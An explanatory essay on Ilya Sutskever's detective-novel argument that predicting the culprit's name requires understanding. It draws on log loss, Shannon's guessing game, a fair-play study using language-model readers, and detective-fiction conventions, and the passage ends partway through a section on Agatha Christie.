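# Guessing the culprit in a detective novel: does predicting the next word require understanding?

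## What is the detective-novel example, and what is it meant to show?

The detective-novel example is a thought experiment about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, presented it publicly at least three times between 2021 and 2023. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word across an enormous collection of texts. Sutskever wanted to explain why anyone should expect such a mechanical exercise to produce understanding. He asked his listeners to imagine a mystery novel at the point where the detective is about to name the criminal. The next word is a name, and he argued that a system must have understood the book to predict it well.

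Much of the example's appeal comes from the choice of word. A system could predict most words in a novel from grammar and the surrounding sentence, with little grasp of the plot, but the murderer's name seems to depend on everything that happened in the previous three hundred pages. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt the conclusion, because the name may be guessable for reasons unrelated to the clues, and a system might predict ordinary words very well and this one badly.

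### Tokens, bets and penalties

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common name such as "Jane" may be one token, and a rarer one such as "Ravenscroft" may be three. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, which is called next-token prediction. In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Sutskever compared this to placing bets, because the text sometimes lets the model narrow its prediction a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. To write, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

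Training usually scores each prediction by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. Suppose the detective is about to speak, and a model gives the vicar a probability of 1/2, the niece 1/4 and the gardener 1/64, with the rest spread over all other possibilities. If the next word is the vicar's name, the loss is 1 bit. If it is the niece's, the loss is 2 bits, and if it is the gardener's, 6 bits. The loss would be zero if the model had given the right name a probability of 1, and infinite if it had given it a probability of 0. If a name takes several tokens, their losses add up. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss over all tokens.

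Most tokens add very little to a decent model's loss because they are easy to predict. Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented* (2017), an extract from Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of the mathematician Claude Shannon, illustrates the principle with a courtroom oath. Nearly every witness answers yes, so the answer gives the court almost no information, while the toss of a fair coin carries a full bit. Most words in a novel are predictable in the same way as the witness's yes. The first word in a mystery that states who did it, the revealing word, is supposed to be one of the exceptions.

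A model can use a clue only if the clue is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Sutskever discussed on the podcast, had a window of about 2,000 words. The detective-novel argument, if it works, also applies only to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Sutskever made this distinction himself in a talk with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, which Alan D. Thompson published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that the network learns about the world in the prediction stage, and that the later stage teaches it how to behave but gives it no new knowledge.

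### Shannon's guessing game

Measuring what a reader knows by what the reader can predict is much older than language models of this kind. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter. After a wrong guess, he supplied the correct letter before the person went on. In the run he published, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69 per cent. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more than one continuation was possible. In a second version, the person kept guessing until they found the right letter, and their first guess was correct for 79 of 102 symbols.

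Shannon used counts like these to estimate how much uncertainty remains about the next letter of English once a reader knows the preceding hundred or so. His estimate was roughly one bit, compared with about 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. Matt Mahoney, who has worked on text compression with neural networks, gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits.

Shannon also saw that prediction and compression are the same skill. A sender can replace every correctly guessed letter in a passage with a dash and send only what remains. A "mathematically identical" twin of the guesser could restore the original, because it would make the same right guesses at the same places. The better the guesser, the less there is to send. Sutskever told Huang that one of OpenAI's two founding bets was that a system that compresses data really well must extract "all the hidden secrets which exist in it".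 In a detective novel, the culprit's identity is one of those secrets.

Shannon's guessing game can be scored by log loss if people bet on their guesses. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. A gambler who stakes a fraction *p* of her money on the symbol that comes ends the round with 27*p* times what she had. The base-2 logarithm of her money therefore grows by log₂ 27 minus her log loss, so she ends up with more money when her loss is lower. A language model is trained in much the same way, to lower its log loss on the next token.

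According to one story, Shannon took the text for his guessing game from the crime writer Raymond Chandler. His paper neither confirms this nor rules it out. The printed passage, about a reading lamp and a shabby carpet, could pass for Chandler, but Shannon gives no source for it. The only book he names as a source of test passages is *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, from which he drew a hundred samples for a larger experiment. *Experiments on predictability of word in context* also describes the passages as coming from a Jefferson biography. The Chandler story may well be true of the lamp passage, but it is not true of the Jefferson samples.

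Shannon explained his guessers' success by saying that anyone who speaks a language has "implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language", which he illustrated with words, idioms, clichés and grammar. He did not mention understanding. He also held that good prediction generally needs only a fairly small number of preceding letters. A guesser who knows no preceding letters does best to say "space", which Shannon calculated from letter frequencies would be right about 18 times in 100. When his subject knew the preceding hundred letters, which is a sentence or two, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. He allowed that structure running over paragraphs and chapters might make English even more predictable, though he thought the figures would become erratic. The word that reveals the culprit is an extreme case of that long-range structure, because in an honest mystery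 a reader who knows only the hundred letters before it has almost no evidence of who the culprit is.

### Three tellings

The earliest of the three tellings is in *What's Next for AI Systems & Language Models* (2021), a conversation between Sutskever and Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Wang asked what had led OpenAI to language models. Sutskever answered that nobody can guess perfectly what comes next, but that a system that guesses really well needs "a meaningful degree of understanding". He then described a reader in the last chapter of a mystery who reaches a sentence that will reveal somebody's identity and is undecided between two people. Someone who has read the book and thought hard about it says, "I think it's probably this person. Maybe that, but probably this."

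In the 2021 version, careful reading improves the reader's odds of naming the culprit but does not solve the case outright. If she moves from even odds between two suspects to three to one, and her favourite turns out to be guilty, she saves about 0.6 bits on that word. Sutskever drew a similarly modest conclusion, that the example shows really good prediction "is connected to understanding". Wang put it more strongly in his reply, saying that getting really good at prediction "obligates you to be good at all these other things".

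Sutskever offered the sentiment neuron as one piece of early evidence. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford and colleagues used a dataset of over 82 million Amazon product reviews to train a network to predict the next byte, which in English is roughly one character. They wrote that it was "not immediately clear" whether such a low-level objective would support high-level representations. They found a single unit whose values fell into two groups, matching favourable and unfavourable reviews. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes how fixing the unit's value at +1 or −1 forces the generated review to be positive or negative.

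This is decent evidence that predicting characters can lead a network to represent something about what a text means, and Sutskever claimed little more than that it "did prove the principle". But detecting sentiment is much easier than identifying a murderer. Opinion is evident throughout a product review, and Radford and colleagues chose reviews as training text because they were looking for sentiment. A mystery writer scatters and disguises the evidence, so many people follow every sentence of a detective novel and still name the wrong person.

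A year later, on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked Sutskever directly what connects predicting with understanding. Sutskever called his reply an intuitive argument. He narrowed the scene from the 2021 version to the last page, where there is "this one word, which is the name of whoever did it". He again gave odds, though slightly vaguer ones, saying that a really good system "might narrow it down to three choices or two choices".

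Sutskever's conclusion, however, becomes stronger within a few sentences. He first says that a good guess "would suggest" that the network has understood something very significant about the novel. He then says that you "cannot guess" the detective's words "without really going deep into the meaning of the novel". The second claim rules out other causes of a good guess, which the first left open, and nothing he says in between justifies this. He does remark that close attention is "how it works for people", which is true, but a language model has read far more novels than any person and may have ways of guessing that people lack.

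The best-known telling comes from a talk that Sutskever and Huang recorded on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). The example had been used in 2021 to explain why a laboratory once thought prediction worth pursuing, but here it was used to explain why a new product was better than the old one. Sutskever said GPT-4's most important difference was that its base model predicts the next word more accurately, and that more accurate prediction leads to "more understanding, real understanding". He then described a detective novel with a complicated plot and unclear clues, in which the detective gathers everyone together and begins to name the criminal. The line people remember, "Predict that word", comes next. Thompson's transcript, which he made with speech-recognition software, runs the two voices together there, so it does not settle which of the men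 said it first.

This version of the example no longer includes the shortlist of two or three suspects or the reader who says "probably". Only the comparison between models is still a matter of degree. Sutskever said that as a network predicts such words "better and better", its understanding keeps increasing, and that "GPT-4 predicts the next word better." He was talking about accuracy on text in general, and did not report that anyone had given GPT-4 a detective novel.

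Huang brought reasoning into the example. He observed that people say deep learning will not lead to reasoning, yet working out the murderer from the characters' strengths, weaknesses and intentions surely takes "a fair amount of reasoning", and he asked how the network had learned it. Sutskever answered that reasoning "isn't this super well-defined concept", that it was still not quite at the level of some of the network's other capabilities, and that letting a model think out loud helped. He thought it fairly likely that business as usual would improve the network's reasoning. In his view, the networks already had many of these abilities but lacked reliability. NVIDIA summarised his answer less enthusiastically, as a suggestion that the capability "may still be on the horizon". On the same day that Sutskever gave the example its boldest form, he declined to say that the model in question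 could reason dependably, which Huang thought solving the mystery would take.

Sutskever gave his other caveat when he told the example in 2022. When Greenberg called prediction and understanding two sides of the same coin, Sutskever agreed, then added that understanding is "a bit of a nebulous concept". It is hard to say whether a system understands something but easy to measure how well it predicts text, so one can work on prediction and hope that understanding follows.

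In the same year as his talk with Huang, Sutskever made a wider claim that didn't involve a novel. He told Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". Bill Benzon, on his blog New Savanna (2024), objected that this confuses the world with the minds of people who write about it. He argued that text records what writers think about reality, so a model of text can at best approximate their ideas and never has access to the reality itself. The objection has some force against the general claim but much less against the detective-novel example, because a fictional murder has no reality behind it except what the author decided. But this also means that knowing how authors make such decisions will help a model predict the culprit, and predicting the culprit that way is not quite the same as solving the crime.

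People still cite Sutskever's 2023 talk. Miessler (2026), in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, uses it to support the view that language models build an internal picture of the world, and openly relies on Sutskever's authority. According to a note in the post, an AI assistant wrote the prose from Miessler's argument. The post adds no evidence about models, but it mentions that Miessler had proposed using a new murder mystery as a test, which is closer to the kind of test the detective-novel example lacks.

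### The argument step by step

None of the tellings sets out its premises. Spelled out, with a charitable reading of what Sutskever takes for granted, they look like this:

1. The text before the revealing word contains clues that settle who did it, or nearly do.
2. A sufficiently good predictor gives the right name a high probability, and does so across many mysteries that it has never met before.
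3. Nothing except working from the clues to the culprit brings that kind of success.
4. Working from the clues to the culprit is understanding the book, or a substantial part of understanding it.
5. So a sufficiently good predictor understands the book, or a substantial part of it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 1 is true of only some novels. If the author hides the decisive fact until the last page, understanding the rest of the story isn't enough to identify the culprit.

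Premise 2 looks like a definition of "sufficiently good", and it is harmless if that means good at predicting this particular word. It is a problem if it means good at prediction overall, because training log loss is an average over all tokens, and a model can have an excellent average while doing poorly on a word that comes once in a book. Premise 2 also assumes that the mystery is new to the predictor, which Sutskever never states. A person who picks up a detective novel usually hasn't read it, but a language model may have been trained on the novel, its reviews and its plot summary, and could then supply the name from memory.

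Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, that naming the culprit reliably requires using the clues. Sutskever asserts it in 2022 with the words "cannot guess", and offers no argument for it beyond the plausibility of the scene. Evidence can also test this premise more directly than the others, since a single method that reliably names culprits while ignoring the clues would refute it. Premise 4 depends on what "understanding" means.

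### Four claims that people run together

The argument above is about an imaginary predictor and does not address how one might come to exist, or whether one does. Listeners tend to infer more than that, and Sutskever's phrasing in different years encourages them to. There are at least four separate claims to distinguish.

1. Success on an unseen book is evidence of understanding.
2. Success is impossible without understanding.
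3. Training a model to lower its log loss will produce understanding.
4. Present models have it.

The claim about evidence is the most modest, and it matches the 2022 wording, "would suggest". The strength of the evidence depends on how often a system with no understanding would succeed. With six equally likely suspects, random guessing would identify the culprit in one book out of six on average, and in ten books running about once in 60 million tries. A decent run of successes therefore makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the system could still be using some other method that beats chance, such as knowing which kind of character tends to be guilty.

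The impossibility claim is that no such route could ever be good enough. It is premise 3 with the word "understanding" added. It makes understanding necessary for success but not sufficient, so naming the wrong suspect doesn't show that a model failed to understand the book. The model may have understood it and been misled, as the author intended.

Wang's "obligates" comes closest to the claim about training, and Sutskever leans towards it when he says that prediction gives researchers a direct way to work on something they could not otherwise reach. The claim about training does not follow from either of the earlier claims. Nobody could run a mile in three minutes without extraordinary lungs, but that does not mean running practice will produce them. Training might lower the average loss for years by improving predictions of other words, without the model ever becoming able to solve mysteries.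 Whether it gains that ability depends on how training works and what is in the training text, which the thought experiment does not cover.

Whether present models understand is a factual question, and the answer may change as models do. In March 2023 Sutskever supported the claim that they do by pointing to GPT-4's better prediction of text in general, which is indirect evidence at best. The direct test is to give models mysteries to solve. But today's chatbots have gone through a good deal of training beyond next-token prediction, and one of them could solve a mystery because of that later training. Present models would then understand, but it would still be doubtful that prediction alone had produced the understanding.

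### What "understanding" has to mean here

On the podcast, Greenberg suggested that prediction "operationalizes understanding", meaning that it turns understanding into something one can measure and improve, and Sutskever answered, "Precisely." This is a sensible research strategy, but treating it as a definition would defeat the purpose of the example. If understanding a novel simply means predicting its words with low loss, then a good predictor understands the novel by definition, and the detective, the clues and the last page add nothing to the argument. The example is informative only if a successful predictor could conceivably lack understanding.

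We can say that a system understands a mystery to the extent that its prediction of the culprit depends on the clues in the same way the solution does. This sense of "understands" meets the condition above and stays close to what Sutskever seems to have in mind.

Suppose the murder took place at nine o'clock. The doctor says he came on the train due at 9.20, but in chapter four a porter grumbles that the train was half an hour early that night. The doctor therefore arrived at 8.50 and has no alibi. If the porter instead says that the train ran on time, and nothing else in the book changes, the doctor's alibi holds and suspicion falls on the niece, who had the only other key. A system that understands the mystery in this sense moves its probability from the doctor to the niece after that edit, but doesn't change its probabilities if the edit only alters the colour of the porter's cap. The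 porter's remark should matter *because* the doctor's alibi depends on that train. If three witnesses had seen the doctor in London at nine, the same remark should make little difference.

Understanding of this kind comes in degrees, as it did for the careful reader of 2021, since a system may follow the timetable and miss the business with the key. It is also narrow, because it doesn't require the system to enjoy the book, notice the jokes or have any experience at all. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience will therefore find premise 4 false however well the system predicts. But this kind of understanding can distinguish two systems that have the same log loss on a single name. Both may give the doctor a probability of 0.9, and so have a log loss of 0.15 bits when the detective names him, one because of the train and the other because the doctor was usually the culprit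 in the novels it was trained on.

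## What would a perfect predictor of the name do?

A perfect predictor would use everything in the text that bears on the name, including details that are not evidence about the crime. A detective inside the story can check the train times and count the keys. A reader can do the same, but also knows that the story is a novel, that somebody planned it, and that only ten pages are left. The best predictor of the text will therefore sometimes choose a different name than the best detective would, and will sometimes be right to do so.

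Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026) describe this difference mathematically in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*. They study fair play, the convention that a mystery gives readers the clues to solve it while still misleading them. To define fair play, they had to specify what different readers know.

### Readers inside and outside the story

In their framework, a reader is a function that takes the story up to some paragraph and returns a probability for each suspect. Two of their idealised readers are internal, meaning they use only the clues, which are the undisputed facts about the case revealed so far in the text. The gullible reader takes clues at face value and, in the extreme case, relies only on one prominent clue. The brilliant reader draws exactly the conclusion the clues support.

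In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, a gullible reader and a brilliant one would name different culprits. Dr Sheppard narrates the book and helps the detective Hercule Poirot investigate. Suspicion gathers around Ackroyd's stepson, who needed money and has disappeared, but the murderer is Sheppard, who used a dictaphone to fake an alibi. The gullible reader trusts the narrator and settles on the stepson. The brilliant reader notices that someone has moved a chair, works out that it hid the dictaphone, and sees that Sheppard's assurances of candour are evasive.

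External readers may use anything, including the habits of the genre and the number of pages left. Real people are external readers with varying amounts of experience. An experienced reader has read many stories from the same source. The know-it-all reader knows the most an external reader can know, which is how likely every continuation of every opening is, but it doesn't know what the author has planned for this particular book.

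The know-it-all reader calculates the probability that a suspect is guilty by adding up the probabilities of all the continuations in which that suspect did it. An ideal language model would have the same information, because the right probabilities for each next token, all the way to the end, determine the probability of every ending. To predict the word that reveals the culprit, the model would also have to split a suspect's probability between names such as "the vicar" and "Mr Green" if the detective might use either for the same person.

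Nobody who has seen only the text so far can beat the know-it-all reader on average. Wagner and colleagues state this for picking a suspect: its favourite is guilty at least as often as anybody else's. The same is true of log loss. Suppose the correct probabilities, given the text, are *p*, and a reader states probabilities *q*. The reader's average loss is then

−Σ *p* log₂ *q* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* + Σ *p* log₂ (*p*/*q*).

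The first term on the right is the uncertainty that the text leaves, which no reader can avoid. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The know-it-all reader states *p*, so for that reader only the first term remains.

### Four suspects

Suppose a novel has four suspects, A, B, C and D. Before any clues appear, a well-read person can tell the suspects apart by their roles in the story. Based on who tends to be guilty in such books, this reader gives them prior probabilities of guilt of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

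The clues give each suspect a likelihood, which is the probability that the book would contain those clues if that suspect were guilty. Suppose the likelihoods are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.1 for D. The real probability of any exact set of clues would be far smaller, but only the ratios matter, and here the clues are six times as probable if C is guilty as if D is. Under Bayes' rule, the predictor multiplies each suspect's prior by their likelihood, then divides by the sum of the products. The products are 0.02, 0.02, 0.18 and 0.04, which add up to 0.26, so the probability that C is guilty is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

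| What the reader uses | A | B | C | D | Log loss if C is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions alone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.74 bits |
| Clues alone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.74 bits |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.53 bits |

So far the arithmetic supports Sutskever's view. Someone who went by conventions alone would name D, and the clues would correct that mistake. The conventions would then help a little, because C is the second most likely culprit by convention.

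If the priors are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 and the clues stay the same, the products become 0.02, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.07, which total 0.16. D then has a probability of about 0.44 and C has 0.375. The optimal predictor now names D, although the clues fit C six times as well as they fit D.

D is still the best guess, because among many books with these priors and these clues, D would be guilty in 44 per cent and C in 37.5 per cent. A reader who always followed the clues to C would be right less often and would lose 2.23 bits on average, compared with 1.68 for the optimal predictor. But a reader who ignored the clues and kept D's probability at 0.7 would lose 2.09 bits. The clues therefore save about 0.4 bits even though the best guess goes against them, because they cut the odds of D over C from 7:1 to 7:6.

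The third premise of Sutskever's argument, that only working from the clues brings success, is nearly true of a perfect predictor. Unless the conventions already make the answer certain, clues that fit one suspect better than another change the best probabilities, so a predictor that ignores them can't be perfect. But it can still do fairly well. With the second set of priors, a reader who named D every time would be right in 70 per cent of books. How much understanding could improve on that depends on how lopsided the priors are in real fiction, which the arithmetic can't show.

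The calculation also assumes that a clue means the same thing to a detective and to a predictor. A detective counts a bloodstained glove in C's drawer against C because murderers sometimes leave such things behind. But someone predicting a novel has to consider that the author chose to put the glove there, and authors also put gloves in innocent people's drawers. Wagner and colleagues assume that the clues in stories follow roughly the same distribution as those a real investigator would meet, which they call the brilliance assumption. This seems a lot to assume about a genre that depends on false trails. Where the assumption fails, the optimal predictor needs likelihoods for what authors write, and those may differ a good deal from the detective's.

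### When the clues are enough

The predictor and the detective nearly agree when a body of stories has what Wagner and colleagues call clue sufficiency. They measure how uninformed a reader is with the average loss formula above, using the know-it-all reader's probabilities as *p*. With four suspects and no information, the figure is 2 bits. A paragraph's effectiveness for a reader is the amount by which it is expected to lower that figure. Stories have clue sufficiency if every paragraph is almost as effective for the brilliant reader as for the know-it-all reader, which means that knowing how such books usually go adds almost nothing to the clues.

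In the four-suspect example, equal priors would make the clues sufficient. The first set of priors is close to equal, and the second is far from it. Wagner and colleagues give the extreme case of a writer who produces the same story every time. Anyone who has read one of this writer's books knows the culprit in the next, however poor the clues are.

In their theory, every reader also starts with equal probabilities for all suspects and stays close to them while the story introduces its characters. But in seven out of ten stories they generated with Google's Gemini 3 Flash for their experiments, the estimated know-it-all reader gave the true culprit more than half of the probability by the third of 25 paragraphs. There can't have been much evidence by then, so the model's writing habits probably revealed the culprit.

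Sutskever's example depends on something like clue sufficiency, though he never mentions it. If the clues are sufficient, the best predictor reasons as well as the best detective, and a low loss on the name is good evidence that a predictor worked out the culprit from the clues. Otherwise, part of its success may come from knowing how detective novels usually go. Since the sufficiency of the clues depends on the stories, two equally capable predictors could warrant different conclusions because one was given more formulaic fiction.

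### The trade-off between surprise and clues

Wagner and colleagues prove a theorem that limits how badly a good predictor can do on a mystery, even though a mystery is supposed to fool its readers. The gap between a misled reader and the brilliant reader must be at least the amount by which the story has misled the first, in bits above total ignorance, plus the amount by which the clues have informed the second.

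With four suspects, both readers begin at 2 bits. Suppose the clues bring the brilliant reader down to 0.8 bits while false trails push a credulous reader up to 3. The story has informed the brilliant reader by 1.2 bits and misled the credulous one by 1 bit, so they are now 2.2 bits apart. The theorem is little more than this arithmetic, but it implies that stories with sufficient clues can't systematically mislead a reader who handles the clues nearly as well as the brilliant reader, because the gap between the two is too small. Such a reader also can't stay close to total ignorance when the clues are informative.

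The theorem is about averages over the stories that a given process would produce, so a perfect predictor can still do badly on a single book. With the second set of priors, the optimal predictor's loss when C is guilty is 1.42 bits, nearly twice that of the reader who used only the clues. But averaged over many books, its loss can't be higher than that of someone who gives every suspect an equal chance.

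The theorem also implies that as clues accumulate, the author must either mislead readers more strongly or keep the clues weak to surprise them. By the last chapter of a fair 300-page novel, a perfect predictor should therefore do much better than a careless one, which supports Sutskever's choice of example.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a reader can find an ending both astonishing and fair because people read in two modes. They form expectations while the culprit is unknown, then reconsider the clues once they know the answer. The hindsight gap is the improvement from the first mode to the second. The researchers warn that hindsight bias can make an unfair ending feel fair, because it seems solvable even though the clues never supported it. Log loss on the revealing word doesn't have this problem, because the model assigns its probabilities before the name appears.

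### Trying the readers out

To test the framework, Wagner and colleagues used language models to simulate readers. For the gullible reader, they told OpenAI's o3-mini to treat the events of the story as real and to ignore the writer's interests. For the know-it-all reader, they stopped a generated story at set points, had the model that wrote it continue to the end several times, usually 20, and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty. This method works only if the author can continue the story repeatedly from the same point, so for published stories they relied on the gullible reader and on human volunteers, who guessed among four suspects after each paragraph. Twenty volunteers read 54 generated stories and 11 published ones between them.

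The scores use the share of paragraphs at which a reader's main suspect is the true culprit, rather than log loss, which can be infinite. The surprise score is one minus that share for the gullible reader. It was 0.642 on ten of Christie's Poirot stories and 0.342 on nine of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories. This means o3-mini's main suspect was the culprit at about 36 per cent of paragraphs in the Poirot stories and 66 per cent in the Holmes stories.

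A fair-play score is the accuracy of a more capable reader, here the volunteers, minus that of the gullible reader. It was 0.325 on five Poirot stories and 0.067 on six Holmes stories. The volunteers named the right person more often in the Holmes stories, at 75 per cent of the points against 66 per cent for Poirot. But o3-mini did nearly as well on Holmes while taking everything at face value, so careful reading gained the volunteers little there. In three of the six Holmes stories, they were less than one paragraph's worth ahead of it.

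These results are consistent with the views of critics, who credit Christie with misdirection and see Conan Doyle as more interested in how a crime was done. But they are weak evidence, and Wagner and colleagues advise treating the scores as relative. The stories are famous enough that o3-mini's training data may have included the answers. Some of the suspect lists are also odd. The four candidates for *The Boscombe Valley Mystery* include the murdered man. In *The Man with the Twisted Lip*, the beggar Hugh Boone turns out to be the missing Neville St. Clair in disguise, yet the list includes both names and only Boone counts as correct. The volunteers did worse than o3-mini on that story. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people expected a twist and passed over the obvious suspect, but some may have solved the mystery and chosen St. Clair.

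Thirteen models wrote the generated stories, usually ten each, and every story had 25 paragraphs. For these stories, the experimenters could compare the gullible reader with an estimate of the know-it-all reader, and in many cases the two differed little. The know-it-all reader led by less than one paragraph in six out of ten stories by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and in four out of ten by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In stories like these, the clues give a capable reader no real advantage. If nothing else in the text points to the culprit, a perfect predictor should divide its probability almost evenly among the suspects.

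The estimates are noisy, though. Across the ten Llama 3.3 stories, the know-it-all reader scored 0.045 below someone who guesses evenly among the suspects, which an optimal reader can't do on average. More advanced models didn't reliably write fairer mysteries. The know-it-all reader's average lead over the gullible one was highest in the stories by Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.491, compared with 0.230 for the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

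An experiment in the appendix shows how knowing a story's source can help a reader guess the culprit. Wagner and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the story so far, along with up to nine earlier stories by the model that wrote it, and asked whom the ending would reveal. They report that this experienced reader came close to the know-it-all reader, and did better than the volunteers, even with no earlier stories. They also told it in the prompt that a language model was writing the story, with instructions to make the clues point to the wrong character until the end. A reader who knows that can rule out the most suspicious character.

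The advantage also varies more than their summary suggests. On the Gemini 2.5 Pro stories that the volunteers had read, the experienced reader scored 0.401 with no earlier stories, compared with 0.213 for the volunteers and 0.455 for the know-it-all reader. But the volunteers beat the experienced reader on stories by five of the ten models, and over all 54 stories it averaged only about 0.16 to their 0.13. When the experimenters included the Gemini 2.5 Pro stories that no volunteer had read, the experienced reader's score with no earlier stories fell to 0.134, and nine earlier stories raised it to 0.426. In that case, examples of the model's work helped far more than the description of its instructions.

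The lack of clue sufficiency is clearest in the stories by an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which named the culprit Blackwood in nine out of ten. Given nine earlier stories, the experienced reader scored 0.308, above the know-it-all reader's supposed upper bound of 0.234. The excess may be due to chance, because that bound is based on only five continuations at each point.

### A mystery without an ending

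Even a reader with complete knowledge of how stories go may not be able to tell who the culprit is. Wagner and colleagues illustrate this with *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. Charles Dickens had finished six of its twelve planned instalments when he died in June 1870. Drood has vanished, and his uncle John Jasper, who is secretly in love with Drood's fiancée, has been behaving suspiciously around the cathedral crypt. A reader with complete knowledge would know how likely each continuation was, but not which one Dickens would have written.

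There is good evidence for Jasper from outside the book. Dickens's friend John Forster recalled that Dickens planned for an uncle to murder his nephew. The illustrator, Luke Fildes, remembered Dickens insisting that Jasper wear a double necktie because he would strangle Drood with it. When Peter Orford, a lecturer in English, asked the public for endings on a website, a clear majority agreed that Jasper did it, according to the University of Buckingham's *Solved*. But the critic Andrew Lang, who wrote about the puzzle for years, finally decided that Dickens himself did not know how the story would end, as Robertson Nicoll's *Problem of 'Edwin Drood'* records. Other writers have continued the book, and in some versions Drood survives.

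If Lang was right, the murderer's name was never settled, and the best prediction spreads probability over several endings. Suppose four fifths of the plausible continuations make Jasper the murderer, and the rest divide equally among four other outcomes. The right probabilities are then 0.8 for Jasper and 0.05 for each alternative, with an average loss of 1.12 bits. No insight into the existing chapters could lower that loss. A system that gave Jasper 0.99 and split the remainder equally would name him more confidently, but would lose about 1.74 bits on average.

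A finished mystery can put a predictor in the same position. The author has chosen a culprit, but if the pages before the revealing word fit two suspects equally well, the best prediction still splits the probability between them.

In Rupert Holmes's musical version of *Drood*, first staged in 1985, the audience votes for the murderer from a list of eight suspects, and Holmes wrote a solution for each result. The show treats Jasper as a false trail and steers people away from voting for him. Someone predicting the ending of a performance should therefore put most of the probability on the other suspects, but most of it on Jasper when predicting Dickens's missing chapters, even though the crime is much the same.

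## How far do genre conventions and author habits go without the clues?

A reader who skips every alibi can still name the culprit more often than chance. She rules out the detective, the police and the butler, ignores the surly nephew everyone suspects in chapter three, and picks the pleasant cousin the inspector cleared early on. If each book has six suspects and she is right in two books out of five, she does more than twice as well as random guessing without understanding any of the crimes.

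A language model might do this far better than she can, by combining many regularities too faint for a person to notice. It also doesn't have to be right every time. If conventions alone can narrow the suspects to the two or three names that Sutskever mentioned in 2022, premise 3 of his argument is false for that level of success.

### The rules of the game

Crime writers published many of these regularities themselves. In his 1928 *Twenty Rules for Writing Detective Stories*, the novelist S. S. Van Dine told authors that the culprit should never be the detective, an official investigator, a servant or a professional criminal. He wanted a single culprit who had played a fairly prominent part in the story and wouldn't ordinarily come under suspicion, such as "a pillar of a church, or a spinster noted for her charities". He also ruled out accidents and suicides as solutions.

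Ronald Knox, a Catholic priest who wrote mysteries, drew up ten rules for the genre in 1929, according to The Open University's *The rules of detective fiction*. Under Knox's *Detective Story Decalogue*, the author must mention the criminal early and must not let the reader follow the criminal's thoughts. The detective can't be the criminal, and twins and doubles are allowed only if the author has prepared the reader for them.

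Suppose twelve characters are still alive after the murder, including the detective, two police officers, two servants and a known burglar. Van Dine's rules eliminate those six. A random guess among the others is right one time in six instead of one in twelve, which reduces log loss by 1 bit. But few readers would have suspected the detective anyway, so the rules mostly produce the shortlist that people mean by "the suspects".

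Van Dine intended his rules to make mysteries solvable by reasoning. He wanted authors to state every clue plainly, and thought some readers would always solve a fair book because they are as shrewd as its author. This supports premise 1, that the clues settle who did it. His bans on certain culprits weaken premise 3, because they let a reader eliminate people without looking at the clues.

Knox describes reading this way himself. G. K. Chesterton's Father Brown stories nearly always hint that the crime happened by magic, but Knox knew that Chesterton was too fair to his readers to end a story that way. Because he could rule out magic, he usually missed the thrill of suspecting the wrong person, but he still seldom guessed the answer.

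### A formula for Agatha Christie

In 2015, the British television channel Drama marked the 125th anniversary of Christie's birth by commissioning a study of how to spot her murderers. Taylor Herring's press release, *How to spot whodunnit*, lists James Bernthal of the University of Exeter, Dominique Jeannerod of Queen's University Belfast and the data analyst Brett Jacob among the panel. They analysed 27 of the 83 books Christie published in her lifetime, and all 27 featured Hercule Poirot or Miss Marple, Quill & Quire reported.

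The predictors included the setting, the main means of transport, the cause of death, the killer's relationship to the victim and when the killer first appears. The panel found that most killers were spouses or blood relatives of the victim. The killer was more likely to be a woman if the main transport was a land vehicle, and more likely to be a man if it was a boat or aircraft or if the victim was strangled. When the setting was a country house, the killer had a 75 per cent chance of being a woman.

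Several of these findings are of little use for guessing the culprit. Christie almost always introduces the murderer in the first fifth of the book, but Jeannerod's team also found that she presents a closed group of suspects near the start, so the innocent probably appear early too. The team found that she describes female killers more negatively than male ones, but a guesser needs to know how killers differ from innocent characters. The finding that a domestic item usually exposes female killers doesn't help either if the item's importance becomes clear only when the detective explains the crime.

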